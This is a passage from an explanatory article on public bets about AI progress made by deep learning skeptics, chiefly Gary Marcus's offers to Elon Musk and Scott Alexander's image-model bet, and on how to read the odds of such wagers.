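# Public wagers by deep learning skeptics on what AI would achieve

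## Deep learning skeptics, public wagers and how to read the odds

Deep learning, the method behind today's language and image models, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Since 2022, some people who doubt that it will soon produce human-level ability have publicly bet money on that view, with written conditions and a deadline. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a bet, which Musk never accepted, and in December 2024 he made a ten-task bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Other wagers, on mathematics, image models and the economy, came before and after. Readers need to know what the skeptics were claiming, and how much a bet can reveal about what a person believes, to interpret any of these wagers.

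### What the skeptics held in 2022

Deep learning skeptics doubt that scaling up deep learning will soon produce human-level general ability. Marcus argued this at length in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), mostly on the grounds that deep learning is unreliable.

Marcus's first complaint was about rare situations. A Tesla in its self-driving mode came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road and recognized neither, so the human driver had to take over. His open letter of the same year, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, explained why he thought such failures would persist. Everyday situations supply enormous amounts of data but rare ones supply very little, so a system that learns from data looks nearly finished long before it is. People get by in unfamiliar situations by reasoning from incomplete information,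 which he thought the popular methods of the day could not do.

He thought the language models of the time reasoned badly too. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Another problem was hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. A later OpenAI system produced the claim that some experts think eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation.

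These examples are good evidence about GPT-3 but rather weak evidence about its successors, because a list of one model's mistakes does not show which of them more training would remove. Marcus's argument therefore depends on his claims about scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and collaborators at OpenAI found that language models improved steadily as they grew and took in more data. Marcus answered that the models were getting better at predicting words in a sentence, which is not comprehension. He added that the "scaling laws" were observed regularities that could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also pointed to work at DeepMind in which larger models gained little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His view of scale is a forecast that people can bet on, unlike the grape juice example.

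Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software uses. He was encouraged by a 2021 competition at the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he summed up the essay as an explanation of why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human across many kinds of task.

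A timeline skeptic has a milder view, expecting AI to reach a given ability later than others predict but not rejecting deep learning itself. Such a person might think larger neural networks will eventually do a research mathematician's job, but in 2040 rather than 2028. Someone can also reject deep learning and still expect rapid progress. One reader commented under Marcus's letter that AGI would definitely arrive by 2029, but through something quite unlike deep learning.

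A bet with a deadline usually doesn't distinguish people who doubt deep learning from people who only doubt the timeline. Marcus's 2022 conditions described what "AI" would be unable to do, however it worked. If a hybrid system of the kind he recommends met them in time, he would lose the bet, though much of his argument would still stand. He would win if deep learning met them two years late, even though that result would support the timeline skeptics' view over his.

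### The parts of a wager

A formal wager has two named parties, a stake from each, a date, resolution criteria and a judge. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who wins, and the judge is the person or panel who rules on whether events have met them.

What a wager can settle depends mostly on its criteria, as a dispute between Marcus and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, shows. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus replied in a 2022 Nautilus essay that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But outperforming radiologists at reading scans is a different condition from replacing them, since a hospital can use a program that reads images better than its radiologists do and still employ all of them for the rest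 of the job. Because the two men had not agreed on criteria in advance, each could go on thinking the facts supported him.

The choice of judge matters for a similar reason. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil counts as correct 86 percent of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009. Luu graded Kurzweil's record in *Futurist predictions* and arrived at 7 percent. Some of that gap may come from which predictions each of them counted, but it is still a reason to be wary of letting forecasters or their critics do the grading.

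An offer is a public challenge that nobody has taken up. It shows what terms the challenger would accept, or at least is willing to be seen offering. It shows very little about people who don't respond, who may disagree, dislike the terms, or be busy with other things. An accepted bet has two named parties and agreed terms, so it shows something about both parties.

### What the odds reveal

Suppose a bettor risks an amount R to win an amount W, and believes the chance of winning is p. On average the bettor expects to gain p × W and to lose (1 − p) × R, so the bet is worth taking when

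p × W > (1 − p) × R.

Adding p × R to both sides gives p × (R + W) > R, and therefore

p > R / (R + W).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of winning at which the bettor expects neither gain nor loss.

In a hypothetical wager, Ana bets $300 against Ben's $100 that no AI system will pass a certain professional exam by the end of 2028. Her break-even probability is 300 / (300 + 100), or 75 percent. If she is 80 percent sure of winning, she expects to gain $20 (0.8 × $100 less 0.2 × $300). If she is only 70 percent sure, she expects to lose $20. Ben risks $100 to win $300, so he needs better than a 25 percent chance that a system passes to expect a profit.

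Ana's three-to-one odds imply that she thinks she has at least a 75 percent chance of winning. She would take the same bet whether she put her chance at 76 percent or 99.9 percent. Ben's acceptance implies that he thinks her chance is at most 75 percent, and he may privately think she has no chance at all.

Further offers could narrow the range, though a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. If Ana refuses to put up $900 against $100, where the break-even point is 90 percent, her confidence might be between 75 and 90 percent. But she might also be 95 percent sure and not want to risk $900 on an exam board.

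Even odds put the loosest bound on a bettor's confidence. Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for wagers on distant events, requires equal stakes, so each party only needs to think its chance of winning is better than even, and the bet doesn't distinguish a mild leaning from near certainty. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern called the site dysfunctional and poorly structured as a prediction market. Gwern's calculations also include the stock market return that the stakes could have earned over decades, which the formula omits. A long bet has to beat that return as well as the break-even point.

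### Betting as a test of sincerity

One argument for betting on forecasts is that people otherwise keep poor track of them. When Wired introduced Long Bets in 2002, it observed that people remember the few predictions that come true, usually because the people who made them want the credit. A wager also leaves a record of the predictions that fail. Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away and, by Marcus's account, said much the same every year afterwards, without penalty. If he had bet on each of those forecasts, there would be a public record of his losses.

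Offering someone a bet is also a way to check their sincerity. If they claim to be 95 percent confident but turn down a bet that breaks even at 75 percent, they should explain why, though they may have a good reason.

The test works better if losing would hurt. Marcus first proposed a $100,000 bet to Musk, which would have tested Marcus far more because the sum is serious for a professor but trivial for one of the richest people alive. Small bets between well-paid people are a weak test of both sides. When the money goes to charity, as on Long Bets, the winner doesn't keep it.

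Publicity distorts the break-even probability more. Suppose Ana writes a newsletter, and the attention from a public bet is worth an amount B to her whether she wins or loses. She should then accept if p × W + B > (1 − p) × R, which gives a break-even probability of (R − B) / (R + W). With B at $100, the threshold drops from 75 percent to 50. At $300 it is zero, and she could sensibly take the bet even if she expected to lose. Several of the people who bet publicly on AI write or speak about it for a living, so B is unlikely to be zero for them. The embarrassment of losing raises the threshold, and for someone with a reputation for being right it might easily outweigh the stake. Outsiders can't measure either quantity, so the break-even figure is approximate even when the terms are exact.

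Wagers are also hard to word because the abilities people argue about, such as understanding or common sense, are difficult to define as conditions. Bettors can make the terms clearer by betting on something narrower, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), but a system may reach that score without having the ability in dispute. Both sides may then agree about who won but still disagree about whether the result mattered.

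Finally, skeptics choose whether to bet. Marcus does so readily, so these wagers mostly reflect his own views. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence but does not doubt neural networks themselves. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes him as holding that intelligence "really is about learning". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, another prominent doubter, suggested placing the Musk challenge on Long Bets. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and AI since 2018, and he scores them each January. This is far more accountable than most punditry, though he has no counterparty and is his own judge. None of the three is a party to the bet with Brundage, so its terms can't be assumed to represent their views.

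### Three earlier bets

People were betting on AI long before deep learning had its name. In 1968 the chess master David Levy beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, in a friendly game at a party. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would. According to *The History of Computer Chess*, McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, split the other side of the bet. Levy was earning £895 a year, so he staked more than half his annual pay at even odds.

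Levy won his ten-year bet. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records the deciding match, in Toronto in 1978, against CHESS 4.7, a program running on a mainframe. The program won one game and drew another, and Levy wrote afterwards that it was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. His broader predictions were much less accurate. In 1973 he had guessed that no program would earn his own title of International Master before 2000, and had dismissed the idea of an electronic world champion as science fiction. The program Deep Thought beat him in 1989, and in 1997, as Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

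The second precedent is a pair of bets about neural networks themselves, made in 1995 between Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called the support vector machine. The stake in each was a dinner. Hinton gives the terms in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, whose title refers to the standard method of training neural networks. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding of why big networks trained this way worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, with the proviso that he would also win if he was the one who worked it out. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

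Hinton says both men were wrong, so each lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had produced the theory by 2000, and people were still using the networks in 2005. Hinton, who is hardly neutral here, argues that neural networks had been held back because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. The two experts' bets set clear conditions about theory and popularity, but neither depended on faster computers or larger data sets, which would decide whether the method succeeded.

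Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, is still running. In 2002 Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) lists stakes of $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a machine and try to identify the machine. Turing didn't specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be, and most of the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) are meant to fill such gaps.

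A committee of three runs the test: one member for each bettor and a third from the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge then interviews all four candidates, the computer and the three foils, by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. A session has at least three trials. The computer has to meet two conditions:

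- At least two of the three judges must classify it as human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

The second condition is sensible because three verdicts are a small sample. If a machine had an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each judge, it would still fool two or more of them in about 22 percent of trials. The ranking requires the machine to look at least as human as most of the humans it is ranked against.

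In 2026 a language model clearly passed a much shorter version of the test. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had nearly 500 people chat with a person and a language model side by side and then pick out the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. The bet's rules would probably allow playing a character, since under them the computer should answer in as human a way as it can and may invent a life history.

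Time is the larger difference. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, while the bet allows two hours per candidate. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus objected to a similar result on the grounds that fooling many people is easier than fooling a trained judge, and two hours gives a judge plenty of time to probe. Still, GPT-4.5 was no longer a leading model by the time the study came out, and the bet's final session may test a machine from 2029.

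Forecasters heavily favour Kurzweil. Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is about this very bet, and in October 2025 the combined forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's probabilities, was 85 percent. If they are right, Kurzweil may well win through a method he did not expect. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes him as confident that researchers would succeed by reverse engineering the human brain, which is not how GPT-4.5 was built. The bet was still open in December 2026. Kapor cannot win before the end of 2029, while Kurzweil may call for a session at any time before then if he finds the money to pay for it.

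## Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk, 2022 to 2026

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 felt like a pivotal year. "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then," he wrote, and he hoped for people on Mars as well. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) expressed doubt that any serious person in AI, other than investors, would agree. The day after Musk's tweet, Marcus published his open letter, which mostly explained why he thought Musk was wrong and ended with an offer to bet $100,000 on it.

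Musk had not defined AGI. Marcus used his own definition, based on human flexibility and reliability, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped bring the term into use, said he was happy with it. People could accept that definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine met it, so Marcus proposed five tasks, adapted from a text he and Ernest Davis had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus.

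### The five tasks

Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do the following, which he listed from the easiest for most people to the most specialized:

1. watch a film and explain accurately what is happening, who the characters are and what drives them
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including questions that go beyond the literal text
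3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a user who is no expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and formalize them, which means rewriting them in a language in which a computer can check every step

Marcus had proposed the film task in The New Yorker in 2014. The cooking task extends a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house.

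Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. If it managed two or fewer, Marcus would win, because in his view nobody could then claim to have achieved the "general" part of AGI. He named no judge and left the other ground rules for them to agree on. He also gave no odds, which suggests equal stakes, in which case he only had to think he was more likely than not to win. He expressed about that much confidence elsewhere in the letter, writing that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent the missing methods and get them into products. He was firmer about robots, telling The Next Web that he did not expect truly general-purpose humanoids at scale this decade.

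Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, thought the bet was fair and matched Marcus's stake. Others followed, and the pool reached $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported this in Fortune in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, which also made the case for the bet to a business audience. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on Long Bets next to the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor. The World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate, and Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that a public debate would be great "with or without cash on the line". Musk did not reply to any of these offers.

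### Arguments about the terms

In June 2024 Marcus clarified that his rule required a single system to do all three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The version of the rule that The Next Web reprinted in 2022 does not include this requirement.

Marcus can reasonably argue that he always meant a single system had to do three of the tasks. The bet was about artificial *general* intelligence, and he had given generality as the reason for requiring three tasks. A film summarizer, a cooking robot and a proof translator built by three companies would not amount to one flexible intelligence. But each of his five predictions was about what "AI" would be unable to do, and nothing in the original wording tied the tasks to one another. The timing is also a little awkward, because a commenter on the letter at Marcus on AI thought that Google's Gemini 1.5 and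 a new version of Claude, which could take in much longer texts, had already done the film and novel tasks. By that count, if different systems could do different tasks, only one more was needed.

The clause probably reflects what Marcus had in mind, but it changed the written terms to Musk's disadvantage. Marcus could add it without Musk's agreement because neither Musk nor anyone else had accepted the 2022 offer. Oddly, six months later the opening condition of Marcus's bet with Brundage referred to "AI systems" in the plural.

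The deadline is also vague, because "in 2029" could mean the start of the year or the end. *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, addresses this ambiguity by choosing the end. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) instead paraphrased the tasks as things AI could not do before 2029. Counting from December 2026, the earlier deadline leaves two years instead of three, a large difference at the current pace of AI.

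Other readers objected that the tasks were too hard to be a test of human-level ability. One pointed out on Marcus on AI that no programmer writes 10,000 faultless lines in one go, without testing and fixing, so an AI far better than any programmer might still fail. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* dropped the "bug-free" condition, which its author called silly and untestable, and required instead that the AI's program have no more bugs than a human's version. The author also did not know what the ban on gluing libraries together meant, and allowed libraries at the rate human programmers use them.

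The proof task has a similar problem. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten noted that published proofs are often wrong or skip important steps, so a machine would need mathematical insight to repair them as it formalized them. "Arbitrary" presumably can't mean every published proof. Manifold's question requires a machine to formalize three quarters of the proofs that mathematicians post to the main preprint server in 2029.

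One of those commenters guessed that fewer than half of all people could do three of the five tasks. Those who could would mostly do the film, the novel and the cooking. An AI system would more likely do the film, the novel and either code or proofs, so it could win Musk the bet without being able to cook, which many teenagers can do.

### Does cooking test the robot or the AI?

A commenter at Marcus on AI objected to the cooking task, arguing that someone could create AGI before anyone built a robot dexterous enough to cook. Marcus's prediction about cooking would then come true for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

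The debate at Astral Codex Ten centered on a comparison with self-driving cars. One side thought that a robot with a suitable body should need no more intelligence to cook than to drive. The other side replied that a car has only a few controls and mostly has to recognize a limited set of things, such as bicycles and road signs, while a kitchen robot has to handle objects that it cuts into pieces, dough that changes shape and liquids that it has to measure. Engineers also had cars to start from, whereas the first robot chef needs a new body. Marcus had made the related point in his letter that every home is different, with its own hazards, while engineers lay out roads in much the same way from town to town.

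The cooking task tests a robot's hardware and its intelligence together, so a failure would not show which was lacking. Marcus evidently saw some force in this objection, since he and Brundage left physical tasks such as cooking out of their 2024 bet so that the result would not depend on hardware. The problem is less serious than it looks in the 2022 offer, because Musk could win without a robot, though he would then need three of the remaining four tasks, which is a stricter test than three of five.

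### The forecasts

Soon after the letter appeared, Barnett put the five tasks to forecasters on Metaculus in a set of questions that included *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. By mid-June 2022, the forecasters already thought Musk would probably win. Astral Codex Ten remarked that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking his side.

By December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave 99 percent to *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*. Traders on Manifold gave 96 percent to *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*. The Manifold question's author planned to use a novel published after the model's training, so that the model could not have picked up other people's analysis of the book. The table gives the later figures for each task.

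| Task | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 99% (December 2024) | – |
| Novel | 99% (December 2024) | 96% (April 2025) |
| Cooking | 26% (2025) | 24% (September 2025) |
| Code | 88% (autumn 2024) | 80% (July 2025) |
| Proofs | 90% (December 2024) | 82% (April 2025) |
| At least three of the five | 96% (December 2024) | – |

The proof forecasts rose fastest, from 83 to 90 percent on Metaculus in the last months of 2024 and from 70 to 82 percent on Manifold between September 2024 and April 2025. The forecast on Barnett's cooking question was 27 percent in autumn 2024 and about the same a year later, even though language models had improved. All these forecasts predate 2026, when AI improved considerably at code and mathematics.

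Cooking is third on Marcus's list, which runs from easy to hard for humans, but the forecasters thought it by far the hardest for machines. The cooking task makes almost no difference to who wins. If the five outcomes were independent, with probabilities of 99, 99, 27, 88 and 83 percent, the chance of at least three successes would be about 98.1 percent. Without cooking, the chance of at least three successes in the other four tasks would still be about 97.5 percent. The outcomes are surely not independent, since a general slowdown in AI would hurt all of them, which may be why the forecasters' own figure was a bit lower, at 96 percent.

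At 96 percent, a person who bet $100,000 on Musk's side at equal stakes would expect to gain $92,000. The forecasters, however, were predicting how Metaculus would rule under its own criteria. A judge who required bug-free code and truly arbitrary proofs, all from a single system, could easily decide differently.

### Robot cooks in late 2026

Metaculus's criteria for the cooking task are much more precise than Marcus's one sentence, and Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces them. Before 2030, a robot has to prepare at least twenty dishes in at least three kitchens not used in its training. The dishes have to come from an ordinary cookbook, use three or more ingredients and involve more than plating and microwaving. The robot may spend up to a week learning where everything is. It may take at most 130 percent of a professional cook's time and fail on at most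 1 percent of dishes.

The failure rate is probably the hardest part. One spoiled dish in twenty is already 5 percent, so a robot that cooks only twenty dishes has to get every one right. A robot that succeeds with 95 percent of dishes on average has about a 36 percent chance of getting all twenty right. Even a perfect run of twenty would be weak evidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. It takes about 300 successes in a row to establish that with 95 percent confidence.

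In 2026 robots made real progress at working in unfamiliar places. In September Adcock (2026), who runs the robot maker Figure, posted four hours of video of its robot doing tasks in 30 rented homes without any new training. The same month Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, described a humanoid robot that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen, threw out spoiled cartons and fetched some medicine that was initially out of view. OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general-purpose model, chose what the robot did next and called on a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. If the same model could also summarize a film and write the code, Marcus and Musk might well disagree about whether the model and the library of skills counted as "a single system".

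Neither of these demonstrations was of cooking, and the robots that did prepare food did so under easier conditions. In June, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported on a robot that fetched bread, microwaved fried chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment. The Metaculus criteria don't count microwaving as cooking. The robot's maker had put the first 100 units into household tests. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) described a machine in Changsha that makes chili fried pork in just over two minutes, but one dish is little evidence that a robot could cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The demonstration closest to Marcus's task may be the one described on December 5 in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026), in which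 a humanoid made a burger from start to finish in a single take and then cleaned up. The company had sped up the video fourfold.

So no robot had come close to twenty dishes in three unfamiliar kitchens by early December 2026. But the roboticist Benjie Holson had already been too pessimistic about how fast robots would improve. In 2025 he published fifteen household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed eleven within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six. He thought reliability was the main obstacle left, since a robot that folds a sock on one table may fail with a different sock under different lighting.

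Holson's six years would be too late for 2029, but he was talking about a useful product, and the Metaculus question requires only a demonstration. The forecasts of about 25 percent predate the 2026 demonstrations in unfamiliar homes and should probably be somewhat higher now. Rodney Brooks would presumably disagree. He told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no deployed humanoid was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

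### The million-dollar offers

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025, and that in five years the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that the first prediction was wrong. He did not offer to bet on the second because he did not understand what "sentient compute" was. Moments later the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

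This bet was far more favourable to Marcus than the 2022 one. He took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, Marcus would win if the best humans still beat AI at even one intellectual task. He thought there were hundreds of such tasks at the time, perhaps millions, and admitted that he would not take the bet if he were Musk.

Some of Marcus's own examples did not fit the reading. Legal briefs without invented cases, Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries are intellectual work, but riding a mountain bike along forest trails and babysitting in an unfamiliar home mostly are not. Musk could reasonably have said that he never promised those two. A written agreement would have had to settle which tasks counted, but the two men never made one. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and received no answer.

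The 2025 prediction failed. Marcus said so, as expected, but Musk's next forecast is better evidence. On August 31, 2026, Musk wrote that by the end of 2027 AI could do anything digital, meaning anything "that doesn't require shaping atoms", at a superhuman level. He would hardly have put that more than a year away if AI had already surpassed every human at intellectual work in 2025.

Marcus again offered a million dollars and again got no reply. He mentions this offer only in passing, without listing tasks or naming a judge. He disputed the new prediction, arguing that AI still made things up, wrote no prize-worthy novels and, by his own count, had solved approximately none of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

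He also described the new prediction as the old one with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. That is mostly fair, though Musk had improved the wording. Excluding physical work removes the argument about mountain bikes and robot cooks, and "anything digital" is easier to check than "smarter". Musk also hasn't postponed his original date, since he said 2029 in 2022 and both of his later predictions were for earlier years. Only the 2025 prediction had failed by December 2026, when the 2027 prediction had just over a year to run and the 2029 prediction had about three.

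### What Musk's silence is worth as evidence

In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk either to take the bet, if he believed what he said, or to admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. They conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to him, so he had little to gain by winning. Accepting would also have meant negotiating terms with a persistent critic and giving that critic years of publicity. For those reasons, Musk might have ignored the letter whether he was 95 percent sure of AGI by 2029 or had tweeted without thinking.

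After the 2024 offer, a reader of Marcus's newsletter set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and 93 percent, including Marcus, thought he would not. If Musk was about that likely to stay silent whatever he believed, his silence is barely evidence of what he believed. His wording is slightly more informative. "I'd be surprised" and "probably" both suggest a probability above one half, which is enough to justify a bet at equal stakes, although he risked nothing by using those words.

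The same market also weakens the offers as evidence about Marcus. Let q be the chance that Musk accepts. With the stakes R and W, the chance of winning p and the value of publicity B defined as before, the offer is worth

q × [p × W − (1 − p) × R] + B.

This example assumes a 7 percent chance (q) that Musk would accept and stakes of $1 million each. If Marcus had thought he had only a 40 percent chance of winning, he would have expected to lose $200,000 on an accepted bet, but only $14,000 by making the offer. The offer would still have made sense if the attention it brought was worth more than $14,000 to him.

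Marcus was almost certainly far more confident than that about 2025, and he had good reason to be. The evidence for his confidence is his argument about needing a single counterexample, and his million-dollar offer adds little to it. The 2022 offer is better evidence of what he believed, because its five tasks gave Musk a real chance of winning the $100,000. In December 2024 Marcus found someone to bet against and staked $2,000.

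## A bet on whether image models could follow complex prompts, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022, while Marcus was waiting for Musk to answer, Scott Alexander made a smaller bet about deep learning with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was also the target of a 2026 wager on AI's economic effects. He and Vitor disagreed about whether programs that draw pictures from a written description, or prompt, would soon learn to put the parts of a scene together correctly. Marcus had argued publicly that this needed a new approach, but he took no part in the bet.

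### The argument about scale

OpenAI released its image model DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. It produced most of the shapes and colours but arranged them wrongly. The model lacked compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and their relations, such as which object is on top of which.

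Google's Imagen, which followed in May, had the same weakness. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus pointed out that it could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed all four times at a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then got the right picture out of Imagen by wording the request differently. Marcus reasoned that since Imagen could draw the scene, its trouble had to lie in connecting language to images. He argued that such models treat a phrase as a string without working out its grammatical structure, so it was wishful thinking to expect them to keep track of who was riding whom.

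Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. Vitor thought the problems were much more fundamental, because the models had no internal model of the world. He called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building human-level AI, and said he was willing to bet.

In *My Bet*, Alexander explained that he was confident because Marcus kept publishing lists of things a model could not do, and the next model kept doing most of them. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it a score of four and a half. In the grape juice story, the drinker no longer died but took a sip to check the taste. Alexander expected image models to improve in the same way. He predicted that within a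 year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all these problems.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus passed on a good objection from Ernest Davis. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the newer model got wrong. Language models' answers also vary between runs, so a model would get a few of the failed questions right on a second attempt even if nothing had improved. Marcus still accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but he saw no sign of real understanding. He offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis, given a day with the future GPT-4, would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

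Alexander declined because he agreed that they would. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he wrote that the real question was why improvement should stop short of human level. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called the irresponsible answer. If GPT-3, at a thousandth of the brain's size, reasoned noticeably better than GPT-2, at a hundred-thousandth, he did not see how GPT-3's mistakes could be strong evidence against a larger network. He gave his own account close to a 50% chance of being true.

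Alexander then gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, and a 66 percent chance that it would arrive without anyone deliberately adding symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put those chances at 10 and 20 percent and said he was willing to bet on both.

At equal stakes, the two men would have taken opposite sides only in the bet about symbolic systems. Both thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not, so both would have wanted to bet on one. Different odds could have solved this. If Alexander had bet $25 against $75 that no shift would be needed, each man would have expected to gain $15. But neither forecast had a deadline, and no judge could have ruled on either until somebody built AGI.

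### Five prompts, ten tries each

The bet with Vitor had a date and a test that anyone with access to the model could repeat. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprinted the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two of them would give five prompts to the best image model that either could get access to, and Alexander would decide which model that was. Each prompt named a style and a scene:

1. stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
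2. oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" for at least three of the five prompts. The loser would pay $100. If the bettors disagreed about the result, Gwern, who had written in favour of scaling, would judge.

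Allowing ten tries per prompt made the test much more lenient than it sounds. If a model drew every object but each of three relations, such as who wears the lipstick, was right or wrong at random with even odds, one image in eight would be correct. A set of ten would include at least one correct image about 74 percent of the time, and the model would have an 88 percent chance of meeting the bet's terms without any understanding of how the parts fit together.

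DALL-E 2 scored zero, worse than the imaginary coin tosser. It tended to combine the parts of a prompt in the most plausible way, so its mistakes were not random. For example, it put the fox's lipstick on the astronaut, because people wear lipstick more often than foxes do. Most of the prompts asked for similarly unlikely combinations, which made up for some of the leniency.

### From DALL-E 2 to GPT-4o

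In September 2022 Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts through Imagen, which was not yet open to the public. Imagen would not draw people, so robots replaced them in the prompts. Alexander judged that Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. He was generous about the basketball prompt, accepting a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer because he thought asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw. He counted two successes for Parti, another Google model, and none for Stable Diffusion.

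Many readers thought the pictures were not good enough. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had his raters look at them. He first asked some of them to guess the prompt from the picture. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral, and one guess put the llama's bell around its neck. Ten raters then judged whether each image matched its prompt:

- Nine of the ten approved the best picture of the cat.
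- They split five to five on the best llama, because the supposed bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the animal.
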